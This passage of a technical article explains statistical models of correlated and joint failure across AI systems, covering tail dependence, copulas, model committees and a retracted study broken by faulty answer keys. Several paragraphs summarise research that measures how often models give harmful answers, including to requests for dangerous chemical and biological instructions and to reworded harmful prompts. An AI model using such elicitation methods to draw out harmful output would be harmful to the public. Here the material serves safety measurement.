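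Ranking the tied failures at random doesn't solve the problem, because the coefficient would then be zero for every pair, including systems that always fail together. For this pair, χ(q) becomes 3q, which is 0.15 at the worst 5%, 0.03 at the worst 1% and zero in the limit. For two systems with identical records, χ(q) would be 10q, which also falls to zero in the limit.

The analyst therefore needs a loss with more than two values, and each candidate measures something different. The simplest is the error rate per day or per condition. A system that answers 1,000 questions a day can have any of 1,001 daily error rates, and χ(q) then measures whether two systems have their bad days together. It no longer shows whether they fail the same users, because both could be wrong on 30% of questions on the same day without missing the same one. Sampling noise also hides some of the dependence, because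 it is independent between systems. With a true failure rate of 5% and only 100 questions a day, chance alone gives the daily rate a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points.

Grading severity keeps a score for each case. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model to score answers to harmful requests as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and counts 0.75 or more as harmful. An analyst can move the threshold a few steps, but the scale stops at 1, so a bad answer and a catastrophic one can get the same score. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. If one judge grades every system, its mistakes can look like joint failures.

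*Log-loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the correct answer, and it has no upper limit. It is 0.9 for a probability of 40% and 6.9 for one of 0.1%. It measures how confidently a model was wrong, but not how much the error mattered. Calculating it requires access to the model's probabilities, and a model can have a moderately high log-loss on a question it gets right.

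A tail-dependence coefficient can be computed for any pair of continuous outputs, but it may have little to do with failure. *Copula Based Fusion of Clinical and Genomic Machine Learning Risk Scores* (2025) defines tail coefficients for two risk scores of breast cancer patients, one based on clinical data and one on gene expression. A high upper coefficient means that both models put the same patients at extreme risk, and both are right if those patients really are at high risk.

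Money lost is the measure closest to what a bank would use, and it includes the severity that the other measures leave out. But it also depends on what people use the system for. Two copies of the same model, one handling payments and the other drafting emails, can make the same mistake on the same day and cause very different losses. Low tail dependence between those losses would reflect the difference in use and could hide the weakness the copies share.

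### Rare inputs, rare conditions and rare days

Whichever loss the analyst picks, they must also specify the dimension along which it is rare, such as days or languages. In a hypothetical example with two pairs of systems, each system answers 1,000 questions a day, ten in each of 100 languages, for 100 days, and fails on about 1.4% of them.

In the first pair, the systems share a search service. On 99 days each fails on a random 1% of questions, independently of the other. On one day the service breaks down and each fails on a random 41%, again independently. In the second pair, the systems never have an outage, but both always fail in one particular language. In the other 99 languages each fails independently on about 0.4% of questions.

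| Axis | Probability that an extreme for one system is an extreme for the other | Shared service | Shared weak language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | B fails, given that A fails | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Languages | B's worst language is also A's | 0.01 | 1 |
| Days | B's worst day is also A's | 1 | 0.01 |

An analyst who examines failures by day would call the first pair fully dependent and the second independent, while one who examines them by language would conclude the opposite. Each conclusion would be correct for the dimension examined. The remedies also differ, since a second search service would help the first pair but not speakers of the weak language.

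Language models can also answer the same question differently each time. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models that their developers had trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of 10,000 sampled answers was harmful for 74% of them. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 1.6% and 64%. Two models that look equally safe when judged on one answer per request can therefore differ in their rare answers.

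### More than two members

*Empirical tail dependence functions in high dimensions* (2026) uses two coefficients that work for any group of members. The joint tail coefficient is the probability that all members are in their worst fraction q, divided by q, as q approaches 0. The extremal coefficient replaces "all members" with "at least one". It works like a count of separately exposed members, so for 20 members it is 20 if their extremes never coincide and 1 if they always do. For a pair, the two coefficients add up to 2, so the t pair above, which has a joint tail coefficient of 0.25, has an extremal coefficient of 1.75.

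In a large pool, the joint tail coefficient has the same weakness as the all-fail rate, because one unaffected member brings it to zero. Gubbels and colleagues instead calculate the share of members in distress at once, where a member is in distress if its outcome is in the worst fraction q of its own outcomes. They count how often this share reaches a chosen level. An analyst can make the test harder by choosing a smaller q, a higher level or a larger pool.

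Gubbels and colleagues applied the method to 20 national stock indices over 1,303 weeks from 1998 to 2022. In 16 of those weeks all 20 indices were in their worst fifth, and in 44 weeks at least 18 were. If the indices were independent, the probability of all 20 being in their worst fifth in a given week would be 0.2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in 10<sup>14</sup>. Normal and t models fitted to the same data also produced joint distress too rarely, and statistical tests rejected both. Common models can fit pairs well and still fit the whole pool poorly.

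The share in distress is easy to apply to AI systems. An analyst could compute each system's daily error rate, mark its worst 5% of days, and record the share of systems beyond that mark on each day. This is the failing share, with failure defined as a day in a system's worst 5%. Because every system has a worst 5% of days whatever its quality, a regulator may prefer a fixed limit, such as an error rate of 10%.

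### Forecasting rare behaviour in one model

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Claude's developer, Anthropic, measure language model behaviour with a quantity whose distribution has a tail. A single answer either shows a given behaviour or doesn't, but the probability that a fixed query produces the behaviour can be any number between 0 and 1. They call this probability the query's *elicitation probability* and use it to forecast how a model will behave when it receives many more queries than its developer could test.

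The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score falls along a straight line once the score is high enough. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to higher scores. On this line, −log p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has 1%, so −log p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or to two thirds of its value. Applying the same factor twice more gives 3.1 and 2.0, so the forecast is about 5% for the worst query in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

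Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, though a factor of ten is a wide margin. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits one curve to all the scores. This improvement is useful because an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate.

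Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They draw answers from a version of the model they have altered to be less safe, then reweight those answers to match the original model. This reduces the number of answers needed by a factor of 10 to 20, but it requires access to the model's weights, which the developers of many commercial models don't provide.

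Each forecast describes one model's tail, so it doesn't show whether another model has the same dangerous queries in its tail. Suppose two models each have an elicitation probability of 50% on one query in 100,000 and a probability of one in a million on every other query. Their forecasts are identical. If the same query is dangerous for both, and each model answers it once, independently, both answers are harmful 25% of the time. If the dangerous queries differ, both answers to either one are harmful 0.00005% of the time.

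Published results weakly suggest that the same queries are dangerous for different models. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times and estimated the risk of every version. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the same version was the most dangerous for both Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B. It raised the probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19% for Phi-4, and from 0.02% to 45% for Qwen. If each model answered that version once, both answers would be harmful about 9% of the time. For another request, about demeaning people because of their gender, the two models had different worst versions. A joint analysis would look for shared worst versions, but two examples can't establish how often they occur.

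Such an analysis would need all the models to receive the same queries. *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* describes a method for estimating η that could then be used. The method puts every model's scores on a common scale, takes the lowest score for each query, and fits the tail of those minimums. A query ranks high only if it is dangerous for every model, and it is difficult to find enough such queries. In a test of 1,000 queries, the ten most dangerous for one model and the ten most dangerous for another would share only 0.1 queries on average if the models were independent, and many real pairs might share just one or two.

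Jones and colleagues also assume that queries in use resemble those in the test, and they leave to later work the question of attackers who adapt to a model. This gap is more serious for a joint estimate, because someone who finds a wording that works on one model will probably try it on others. Dangerous queries could therefore reach several models together more often than a random sample of queries would suggest.

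## Copula models of joint failure

Copula models estimate how often ten or twenty systems fail together, which error correlations and pairwise tail-dependence coefficients do not show. An analyst assumes a formula for the dependence between systems and fits it to each system's failure rate and the dependence measured between pairs. The fitted model then gives a probability for any pattern of failures, including patterns that have never occurred. These probabilities can depend as much on the assumed formula as on the data.

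### Sklar's theorem

In 1959 the mathematician Abe Sklar proved that every joint distribution separates into the distribution of each loss taken alone and a function that carries all the dependence between them. That function is the *copula*. For two losses X and Y,

Pr{X ≤ x and Y ≤ y} = C(F<sub>X</sub>(x), F<sub>Y</sub>(y)),

where F<sub>X</sub>(x) is the probability that X is at most x, F<sub>Y</sub>(y) is the probability that Y is at most y, and C is the copula. The theorem also works in reverse, so any copula combined with any two loss distributions gives a valid joint distribution.

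Suppose two losses each stay below $1 million 95% of the time. If they are independent, the copula is C(u, v) = uv, and both stay below $1 million 90.25% of the time. If they always rise and fall together, the copula is C(u, v) = min(u, v), and both stay below $1 million 95% of the time. The probability that both exceed $1 million is therefore 0.25% in the first case and 5% in the second, although each loss has the same 5% chance of exceeding $1 million in both cases.

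Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, uses this separation to study workflows in which AI takes over some steps. In a delivery business, for example, forecasting, warehouse picking and delivery each get their own distribution of costs or delays, and a copula links them. If a robot replaces the warehouse staff, the analyst can replace the warehouse's distribution and keep the other two. Perrier demonstrates this in a simulation because records of AI losses are scarce, and suggests using distributions from comparable machinery until better data arrive. A copula is harder to obtain this way, because an analyst may be able to estimate from records of older machines how often a picking robot will stop, but not whether it will stop on the same days that the forecasting model goes wrong.

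### The one-factor Gaussian model

The copula model that banks use most gives every member of a pool a hidden score. For system i the score is

Z<sub>i</sub> = √ρ M + √(1 − ρ) ε<sub>i</sub>.

Here M is a factor that all the systems share, such as the difficulty of the case or the state of a common supplier, and ε<sub>i</sub> is noise that affects only system i. M and the noise terms are independent standard normal variables. The square roots keep the variance of each score at 1 and make the correlation between any two scores equal to ρ, the *latent correlation*.

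A system fails when its score exceeds a threshold set by its failure rate. For a failure rate of 5%, the threshold is 1.645, because a standard normal variable exceeds that value 5% of the time. Some papers instead treat low scores as failures, which changes only the signs.

For a given value m of the shared factor, only the noise still varies, so the systems fail independently. Each one fails with probability

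Φ((Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) + √ρ m) / √(1 − ρ)),

where p is the failure rate, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is its inverse. In a large pool the failing share will be very close to this probability. The formula has the same structure as Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function, with a particular shape for the distribution of difficulty.

With a failure rate of 5% and a latent correlation of 0.5, half of all the systems fail under a condition so bad that only one in 100 is worse. Such a condition has m = 2.326. Multiplying m by √0.5 gives 1.645, which offsets Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.05) = −1.645, and Φ(0) is 0.5. The table shows the same calculation for other conditions and for a lower latent correlation.

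| Condition | m | Failing share, ρ = 0.5 | Failing share, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | 1% | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 1.28 | 15% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 78% | 38% |

With the higher latent correlation, the systems fail less often in the median condition and much more often in rare conditions, because the overall failure rate is the same 5%.

### The calibration trap

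The columns for latent correlation and error correlation are easy to confuse. When the latent correlation is 0.5, two of these systems fail together on 1.22% of cases, so their error correlation is (0.0122 − 0.0025) / 0.0475 = 0.20. An analyst who measures 0.20 in the failure records and enters it in the model as ρ, the latent correlation, will expect 25% of the systems to fail in the 1-in-100 condition, when the correct figure is 50%.

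Underestimating ρ is a far more serious mistake when the systems vote. If the true ρ is 0.5, the majority of a very large pool is wrong on 1% of cases. A model with ρ set to 0.2 puts the rate at about one case in 8,500, which is too low by a factor of 85.

The *tetrachoric method* avoids this error by using the latent correlation at which the model reproduces the observed joint failure rate. An analyst can also check a finished model by comparing how often two systems fail together in the model and in the data. The wrongly calibrated model gives a rate of 0.52%, less than half of the 1.22% in the data.

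The gap between the latent correlation and the error correlation widens as failures become rarer. A latent correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an error correlation of 0.33 at a failure rate of 50%, 0.20 at 5%, 0.12 at 1% and 0.05 at 0.1%. Knight and Leveson's error correlation of about 0.02 would correspond to a latent correlation of roughly 0.35 if all their versions had failed at the same rate.

Calibrating a model to the correct failure rate and error correlation does not determine which copula to use. The earlier pools of 20 systems had a failure rate of 5% and an error correlation of 0.19, which corresponds to a latent correlation of 0.48. All 20 systems fail together on about one case in 19,000 under the Gaussian model, one in 100 under the common-shock model, and one in 122,000 under the beta-binomial model.

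### What other copulas can represent

Copula families differ in how much tail dependence they allow. *Factor copula models for mixed data* (Kadhem and Nikoloulopoulos, 2019) compares several families at the same rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the observations. At a rank correlation of 0.5, the tail-dependence coefficient for large losses is zero for the Gaussian copula, 0.45 for a t copula with 3 degrees of freedom and 0.73 for the Joe copula.

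A *t copula* applies the shared random multiplier from the earlier t pair to the whole pool, so it suits systems that all become erratic at once. But it is symmetric, so extremely good results coincide as often as extremely bad ones. That is hard to justify for systems that share an outage but have nothing comparable that makes them all do unusually well at once.

The *Clayton copula* concentrates dependence in one tail of the distribution, and analysts can rotate it so that this tail contains the large losses. It can therefore describe systems that are only weakly related on good days but fail together on bad ones. Its basic form uses a single parameter for every pair of systems, so it can't represent stronger dependence between two models from the same developer than between two from different developers.

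The *Marshall-Olkin copula*, which comes from reliability engineering, describes components that fail either from shocks of their own or from a common shock. It is the only copula compared here that lets two components fail at exactly the same instant with positive probability, so it is the natural choice for modeling outages at a shared supplier. Apart from the common shock, however, the systems fail independently, so the model leaves out cases that are merely harder than usual. A full version allows a separate shock for every subset of the pool, which means more than a million shocks for 20 systems. In practice an analyst would keep only a few, perhaps one for each supplier.

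The next table shows all four copulas fitted to the same data, in which each system fails on 5% of cases and both systems in any pair fail together on 1.22%. The last column gives the probability that a second system fails severely when a first one does. Severe failures here are those bad enough that each system commits them on only 0.1% of cases.

| Copula | Fitted parameter | Failing share, 1 in 100 | Failing share, 1 in 1,000 | Second severe failure |
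|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | ρ = 0.50 | 50% | 78% | 5% |
| t, 4 degrees of freedom | ρ = 0.31 | 49% | 75% | 18% |
| Clayton, for large losses | θ = 0.36 | 49% | 75% | 16% |
| Common shock | θ = 0.21 | 100% | 100% | 21% |

Once the model matches the observed pairs, the number of systems that fail in the ordinary way is almost the same under the Gaussian, t and Clayton copulas, even in the 1-in-1,000 condition. Tail dependence matters much more for severe failures, which coincide three to four times as often under the t and Clayton copulas as under the Gaussian.

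The common shock also implies a different pattern of ordinary failures. Every system fails in the 1.06% of cases where the shock hits, and the failing share is about 4% in all other cases. An operator who could cope with half the pool failing would be safe in the 1-in-100 condition under the Clayton copula, but would lose every system under the common shock.

### Records of 0 and 1, and a study of bank failures

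Sklar's theorem guarantees a unique copula only if both losses vary continuously. A 0/1 record has one threshold, between success and failure, so for two systems it determines the copula's value at only one point. In the example above, that value is C(0.95, 0.95) = 0.9122, and all four copulas match it.

Testing more systems helps somewhat, because the distribution of the share of systems that fail can reveal a common shock. But distinguishing 78% from 75% in a condition that arises once in 1,000 cases would require an enormous number of test cases. An analyst with only right-or-wrong grades cannot realistically choose between the Gaussian and Clayton copulas, but the choice matters once the analyst extrapolates to worse failures.

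Because far fewer than 5% of the banks in their sample failed, Calabrese and Osmetti (2014), in *Modelling cross-border systemic risk in the European banking sector*, modelled when a bank failed rather than whether it failed. Their records cover 1,802 German, 602 Italian and 265 British banks between 1995 and 2012. They used the time to failure for each bank that failed and treated the surviving banks as *censored* observations, meaning that their time to failure was known only to be longer than the observation period.

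A pair of banks can contribute information even if neither failed. If both failed, the calculation uses both failure times. If one failed, it uses that bank's failure time and the fact that the other lasted longer. If both survived, it uses only the lower limits on their survival times. Calabrese and Osmetti fitted a Marshall-Olkin copula in this way, with a parameter θ between 0 and 1 that they interpret as the weight of shocks common to both countries. For Italy and Germany, θ was 0.55 when they used only the banks that failed and 0.83 when they added the survivors. It also rose for the two country pairs that include Britain, although the paper gives conflicting values for those pairs before survivors were added.

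The Marshall-Olkin copula fitted better than a Gaussian copula and two alternatives according to the Akaike criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. A goodness-of-fit test rejected none of the four. Some of the dependence may come from the way Calabrese and Osmetti formed the pairs. They ranked the banks in each country by predicted risk and matched them in that order, so a risky Italian bank was paired with a risky German bank. Both would tend to fail early even without a common shock.

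Testers of AI systems could record times in the same way. For example, they could count how many attempts an attacker needs before each system gives a harmful answer, or how many steps an agent completes before its first serious error. If a system withstands all 1,000 attempts in a test, its count would be censored at 1,000. These counts can take many values instead of just pass or fail, so they contain more information about the copula, provided that every system faces the same attacks or tasks in the same order.

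### The Gaussian copula in credit markets

Credit analysts know the one-factor Gaussian model as the Vasicek model, after Oldrich Vasicek, who used it in 1987 to derive the distribution of losses on a large loan portfolio. The Basel II international capital rules of 2004 use it to estimate the loss in a 1-in-1,000 year. In 2000 David X. Li showed how to use a Gaussian copula to link the default times of different borrowers. Banks and investors widely adopted the method for *collateralised debt obligations*, which divide the losses on a pool of loans into slices. The lowest slice absorbs the first losses, and the top slice loses money only if a large part of the pool defaults.

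The copula made these slices easy to price with a single number, the correlation between loans. Traders could also work backwards from a slice's market price to the correlation that would produce it. Every slice of the same loan pool should have given the same correlation, but each gave a different one. Traders kept the formula anyway and used a separate correlation for each level of loss.

A single correlation fails in the same way for AI systems if a common shock causes their joint failures. Suppose all the systems in a large pool fail together on 1% of cases, and about 4% of them fail on each remaining case. The probability that more than 10% of the pool fails is then 1%, and it is also 1% for more than 50% and more than 90%. The Gaussian model needs a latent correlation of 0.03 to match the probability at the 10% threshold, 0.50 at the 50% threshold and 0.85 at the 90% threshold. With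 a correlation that correctly describes mild outages, the model would treat a total outage as practically impossible.

For subprime mortgages, the inputs were a larger problem than the formula. Analysts relied heavily on records from years when American house prices were rising, which gave little indication of how mortgages would perform if prices fell nationwide. When prices did fall, many slices with top credit ratings suffered heavy losses. Careless lending and optimistic estimates of default rates would have caused losses under any copula, so the formula was only part of the cause. But the top slice is extremely sensitive to the correlation. In the vote example, raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.5 made it 85 times as likely that more than half the pool would fail, and an investor who loses money only in that event faces the same increase in the chance of a loss.

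### Choosing which language models to combine

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu apply the Gaussian copula to language models in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*. They gave 12 models 8,366 true-or-false questions adapted from a medical exam. The latent correlations between models averaged 0.55, with values of about 0.7 to 0.8 for models from the same developer and about 0.4 to 0.5 for models from different developers. On classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the average was 0.90.

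The paper proves that if errors were independent, the best group of five would be the five most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a slightly less accurate model may add more information than a more accurate one. The paper's method starts with the best model and at each step adds the one that gives the most new information about the correct answer. It chose GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235b, kimi-k2 and Gemini-2.5-flash, while a ranking by accuracy put four OpenAI models first. Averaged over all runs, the method's groups of five were wrong on 16.3% of questions, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models.

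The improvement is small. The selection method works directly from counts of observed answers, so the improvement isn't evidence for the Gaussian copula. In a separate comparison, Turkmen and colleagues fitted the copula to the pairs, simulated errors from it, and found that the number of models wrong on the same question had nearly the same distribution as in the real data. The fitting doesn't guarantee this match, so it counts in the copula's favour. However, they used the same questions for fitting and checking, and judged the match from a chart.

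Adding models did not always reduce the error. On MMLU, the multi-subject exam, the error was 14.1% with six models and about 17.1% with all 13. The increase came mainly from how the method combines answers. It looks up the most likely true answer for each pattern of model answers. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 patterns, but the training data contained only 8,000 questions, so many patterns were rare or absent.

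### The error that remains in an infinitely large committee

Even with perfect knowledge of the patterns, correlated errors limit what a larger group can achieve. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* derives the limit for models with equal failure rates and equal correlations, and so do Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. As the committee grows, the members' own noise averages out and only the shared factor remains. The majority is wrong whenever that factor is bad enough to make more than half of the members fail, so the error rate approaches

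Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) / √ρ)

for members that each fail at a rate p below one half. With independent errors it would approach zero.

For members that are wrong 20% of the time and have a latent correlation of 0.55, the limit is 12.8%, so even an unlimited number of them would remove only slightly more than a third of a single model's errors. Li and Hai measured latent correlations between open-weight models of different families, and the middle 90% ran from about 0.24 to 0.85. Over this range the limit runs from 4.3% to 18%, so between 21% and 90% of a single model's errors would remain.

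The formula applies to committees whose members are all alike, and real ones can behave differently. Li and Hai also measured the votes of real committees of up to 25 models. Increasing the number of members from three to 25 reduced the average loss from 0.245 to 0.194 in fact-checking, and reduced it modestly in reviewing code and judging truthfulness. In checking mathematics, the loss rose slightly, from 0.895 to 0.921. Many of the smaller models were close to guessing on that task, so extra members added little information.

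### Predicting committee errors from measured correlations

The same study contains the more demanding test of the copula. Li and Hai asked 28 models, 20 of them open-weight, to approve or reject items in four tasks. The items were factual claims with evidence, solutions to mathematics problems, short programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model voted four times on each of 1,557 items, for a total of 174,384 votes.

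The study estimated separate correlations for good items, which a committee should approve, and bad ones, which it should reject. The average latent correlation between open-weight models from different families was about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. Repeated votes by the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, so asking one model three times and taking the majority reduced the loss by only 0.001.

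On bad items, the correlation was 0.48 between models from the same family and 0.60 between models from different families. After adjusting for ability and task, Li and Hai found no clear difference. This conflicts with the medical exam results, where models from one developer were much more alike. Li and Hai's choice of models may explain the conflict, since their largest family ranges from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and its smallest and largest members have very different abilities. Picking models from different developers therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the correlation, so a buyer should measure it.

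For the test, Li and Hai estimated failure rates and correlations on the odd-numbered items and predicted losses on the even-numbered ones. The committees had three, five, seven or nine members, and a member could be a repeated vote by the same model. The loss was the share of good items rejected plus a weighted share of bad items approved, and they used five different weights. They predicted the loss for every approval rule, from approval by a single member to unanimity.

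| Model of dependence | Variation in loss explained (R²) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| A separate correlation for each pair | 0.967 | 0.088 |
| One correlation for the whole committee | 0.906 | 0.148 |
| Independence | 0.840 | 0.193 |

Using measured correlations clearly improved the predictions, and using a separate correlation for each pair improved them further. The R² values are high partly because losses differ greatly between tasks and between weights, and these large differences are easy to predict. For a single task and a single weight, the best model's R² ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, with a median of 0.94.

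The improvement in decisions was smaller. Li and Hai used the predictions to choose how many approvals a committee should require. A simple majority rule had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the rule assuming independence reduced the loss to 52.50, and including the correlations reduced it to 50.77. More than four fifths of the benefit thus came from accounting for the individual failure rates and the loss from each mistake.

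Li and Hai also show when unanimous approval is suspicious. If members' votes are more correlated on bad items than on good ones, a bad item that one member wrongly approves is often approved by all of them. In their nine-member example, eight approvals are stronger evidence of a good item than nine.

The test supports the Gaussian copula for small committees that make frequent mistakes, but it provides hardly any evidence about rare conditions. Each task left at most 200 items for checking, so a condition that arises once in 1,000 cases would probably not appear among them. The overall fit would not reveal a mistake about rare events either. If the model put the probability that all nine members approve a bad item at 0.1% when it was really 1%, the predicted loss with equal weights would be off by only 0.009, about a tenth of the best model's typical error.

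Separate correlations for each pair gave the best predictions, but they are harder to estimate for larger pools, because 100 systems have 4,950 pairs and the estimates have to be consistent with one another. If A and B have a latent correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. Estimates made pair by pair often violate such constraints. Li and Hai had to adjust 77% of the correlation matrices in their main analysis for this reason, even though no committee had more than nine members. About 18% of the pair estimates also reached the limits of what can be estimated from two 0/1 records, for instance because one model made errors only where the other did too.

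The correlations can also depend on how people use the models. When Li and Hai let 11 open-weight models reason step by step before voting, the latent correlation on false claims in the fact-checking task fell by about 0.19 for the pairs they could compare. They found no clear change for eight leading commercial models, but they could make an estimate for very few of those pairs. The tetrachoric method works least well for models that rarely fail, which operators are most likely to trust, because these models make too few errors for a reliable estimate.

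## A test on 67 language models and its correction

Li and Hai tested a Gaussian copula on committees of at most nine votes. Chen ran a similar test on a pool of 67 language models, where a wrong assumption about dependence should matter much more. In June 2026, Chen reported that all 67 models failed together about two and a half times as often as a correctly calibrated one-factor Gaussian model predicted. Chen withdrew the finding in September because an audit had traced every joint failure on the main test to a mistake in the evaluation.

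### The June result

The 67 chat models came from 21 providers and ranged from expensive flagships to small open-weight models. Chen's main test used MATH-500, a public set of mathematics problems with short written answers. A program compared each model's final answer with a reference answer, and Chen kept the 330 questions that every model had answered. The program marked all 67 models wrong on 17 of these questions (5.2%).

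The one-factor Gaussian model, with an average latent correlation of 0.78, predicted an all-fail rate of 2.1%, or about seven questions. A Gaussian copula with a separate correlation for each pair did only slightly better, at 2.3%. Chen avoided the calibration mistake described in the previous section, which is to use the average error correlation, here 0.53, in place of the latent correlation. That would have lowered the prediction to 0.16% and made the observed rate 32 times the predicted one.

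The gap between the observed all-fail rate and the Gaussian prediction also grew with the size of the pool. Chen compared the two rates for randomly drawn groups of each size. The two rates agree for pairs, because the Gaussian model is calibrated on pairs. For larger groups, the ratio of observed to predicted rose steadily, reaching about 2.5 for the full pool. Chen proved that a common shock would produce this pattern. As the pool grows, the true all-fail rate levels off at the probability of the shock, while the Gaussian prediction keeps falling towards zero. Chen therefore concluded that the models shared a blind spot, a set of questions that none of them could answer.

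Other tests seemed to confirm this. All the models failed on 13 of 298 harder mathematics problems, and 18 models all failed on five of 63 programming-contest problems. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, 52 models answered 130 questions with the answer options, and at least one model got each question right. Chen then removed the options, had 18 models write their own answers, and had a panel of five other models grade them. All 18 were wrong on 10 of 79 questions, or 12.7%. Chen inferred that a task's format, rather than its subject, determined whether models failed together.

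### What the audit found

Chen published the correction on the study's web page, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026). Of the 17 MATH-500 questions, 16 had grading defects and one involved a truncated answer. Some reference answers, such as "x=5" and "864 inches²", were in a form that the grading program could not match with any response, so it marked even correct solutions wrong.

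| Test | All-fail questions, June | All-fail questions, after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 0 of 330 |
| MATH-Hard | 13 of 298 | 0 |
| Programming contests | 5 of 63 | 0 |
| Science, free response | 10 of 79 | 0 of 54 |
| Science, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1 of 124 | 1 of 124 |

The free-response science test had a different fault. Most of the ten questions had no definite answer once their options were removed. An invented example is a question that asks which of four compounds is the most acidic but doesn't name the compounds. Chen screened the questions for this fault before collecting new data, and 54 passed. At least one model answered each of the 54 correctly, although every model would have failed four of them if an answer counted as correct only when all five judges accepted it.

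Some of the programming problems have several correct outputs. After Chen added checkers that accept all of them, at least one model solved each programming problem. In June, Chen had tried to exclude grading errors by keeping only problems whose reference solution passed the grader. But a reference solution may well print exactly the output on file, and so pass even if the grader rejects every other correct output. The one remaining question that every model failed, from the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro, is also doubtful, because raters who judged it blind found it ambiguous.

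The June grading also had errors outside the 17 all-fail questions. The highest accuracy of any model on MATH-500 was 83.6% in June (276 of 330 correct) and is 98.8% after the audit (326 correct). Whichever model now has 326 correct answers had at most 276 in June, so at least 50 of its results changed from wrong to right. At most 17 of those changes can be on the all-fail questions, so at least 33 are on questions where the June grading had marked at least one other model right.

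Errors of that second kind probably also distorted the correlations between models, and so the predictions based on them. The corrected test therefore doesn't show whether the Gaussian copula predicts too few joint failures or too many. The gap between the June prediction of 2.1% and the corrected count of zero isn't evidence that it predicts too many. An all-fail rate of 2.1% is also impossible in the corrected data, since the models in a pool can't all fail more often than the best of them does.

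Chen had made several checks in June, but they all missed the problem because they reused the same grades. The 90% confidence interval for the 2.5-fold gap ran from 1.7 to 3.4, but it accounted only for chance in which questions were sampled. Drawing different groups of models could not reveal the problem when the grader rejected every model's answer. The five judges of the science answers agreed well with one another, but they judged only whether an answer matched the reference, so their agreement was not evidence that anyone could have worked out the reference from the question.

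The withdrawn figures are still in the June version of the paper and in coverage based on it. TeckNexus, a trade website, reports the jump from near zero to 12.7% as a finding and warns businesses that joint failure limits them most on open-ended tasks.

### How a faulty answer key imitates a common shock

If 1% of the reference answers in a test are impossible to match, a pool of perfect models will have an all-fail rate of 1%. The error correlation between any two of them will be 1, because the grader marks them wrong on the same questions and no others.

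If 20 imperfect models fail independently on 4.04% of questions, and 1% of the reference answers are again impossible to match, their grades will show an error correlation of 0.19 although the true correlation is zero. These grades have the same distribution as those of the earlier pool of 20 systems with a common shock, so no statistic computed from them can distinguish the two pools.

Faulty answer keys also reproduce the growing gap. Genuine joint failures usually become rarer as the pool grows, since each added model may get the question right, but a question with a faulty key is marked wrong for every model, however many there are. The table shows the earlier beta-binomial model with faults added to 1% of the answer keys.

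| Models in the pool | True all-fail rate | Measured all-fail rate | Share of measured all-fail questions with a faulty key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.16% | 2.15% | 47% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 1.09% | 91% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 99% |
| 20 | 0.0008% | 1.00% | 99.9% |

Testing more models therefore makes the questions they all fail a worse sample of genuine failures. If there is no real common shock, nearly all the questions that every model still fails at the end are errors in the test. Chen now makes a similar point on the study's page, saying that the statistical pattern shows that something affects all the models, but that you have to read the questions to find out what it is.

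Such faults are common enough to matter. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* sorts them into ambiguous questions, incorrect answer keys and grading issues, such as a program that accepts "4" and rejects "$4.00". According to Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, an article about the same work, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third lowest among its competitors on the unrevised benchmarks and higher on the revised ones. A grading fault changes the ranking in this way only when it affects some models more than others. People who use a benchmark only to rank models therefore have little reason to notice a fault that affects every model equally, even though it directly raises the all-fail rate.

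Grading errors can also hide joint failures. Suppose all 67 models get a question wrong, and the grader wrongly accepts 1% of wrong answers, independently for each model. The chance that it accepts at least one of the 67 answers is 1 − 0.99<sup>67</sup>, or 49%, so about half of the questions that every model got wrong would be missing from the all-fail count. Auditing only the questions counted as all-fail can't recover the missing ones, so it can only lower the count.

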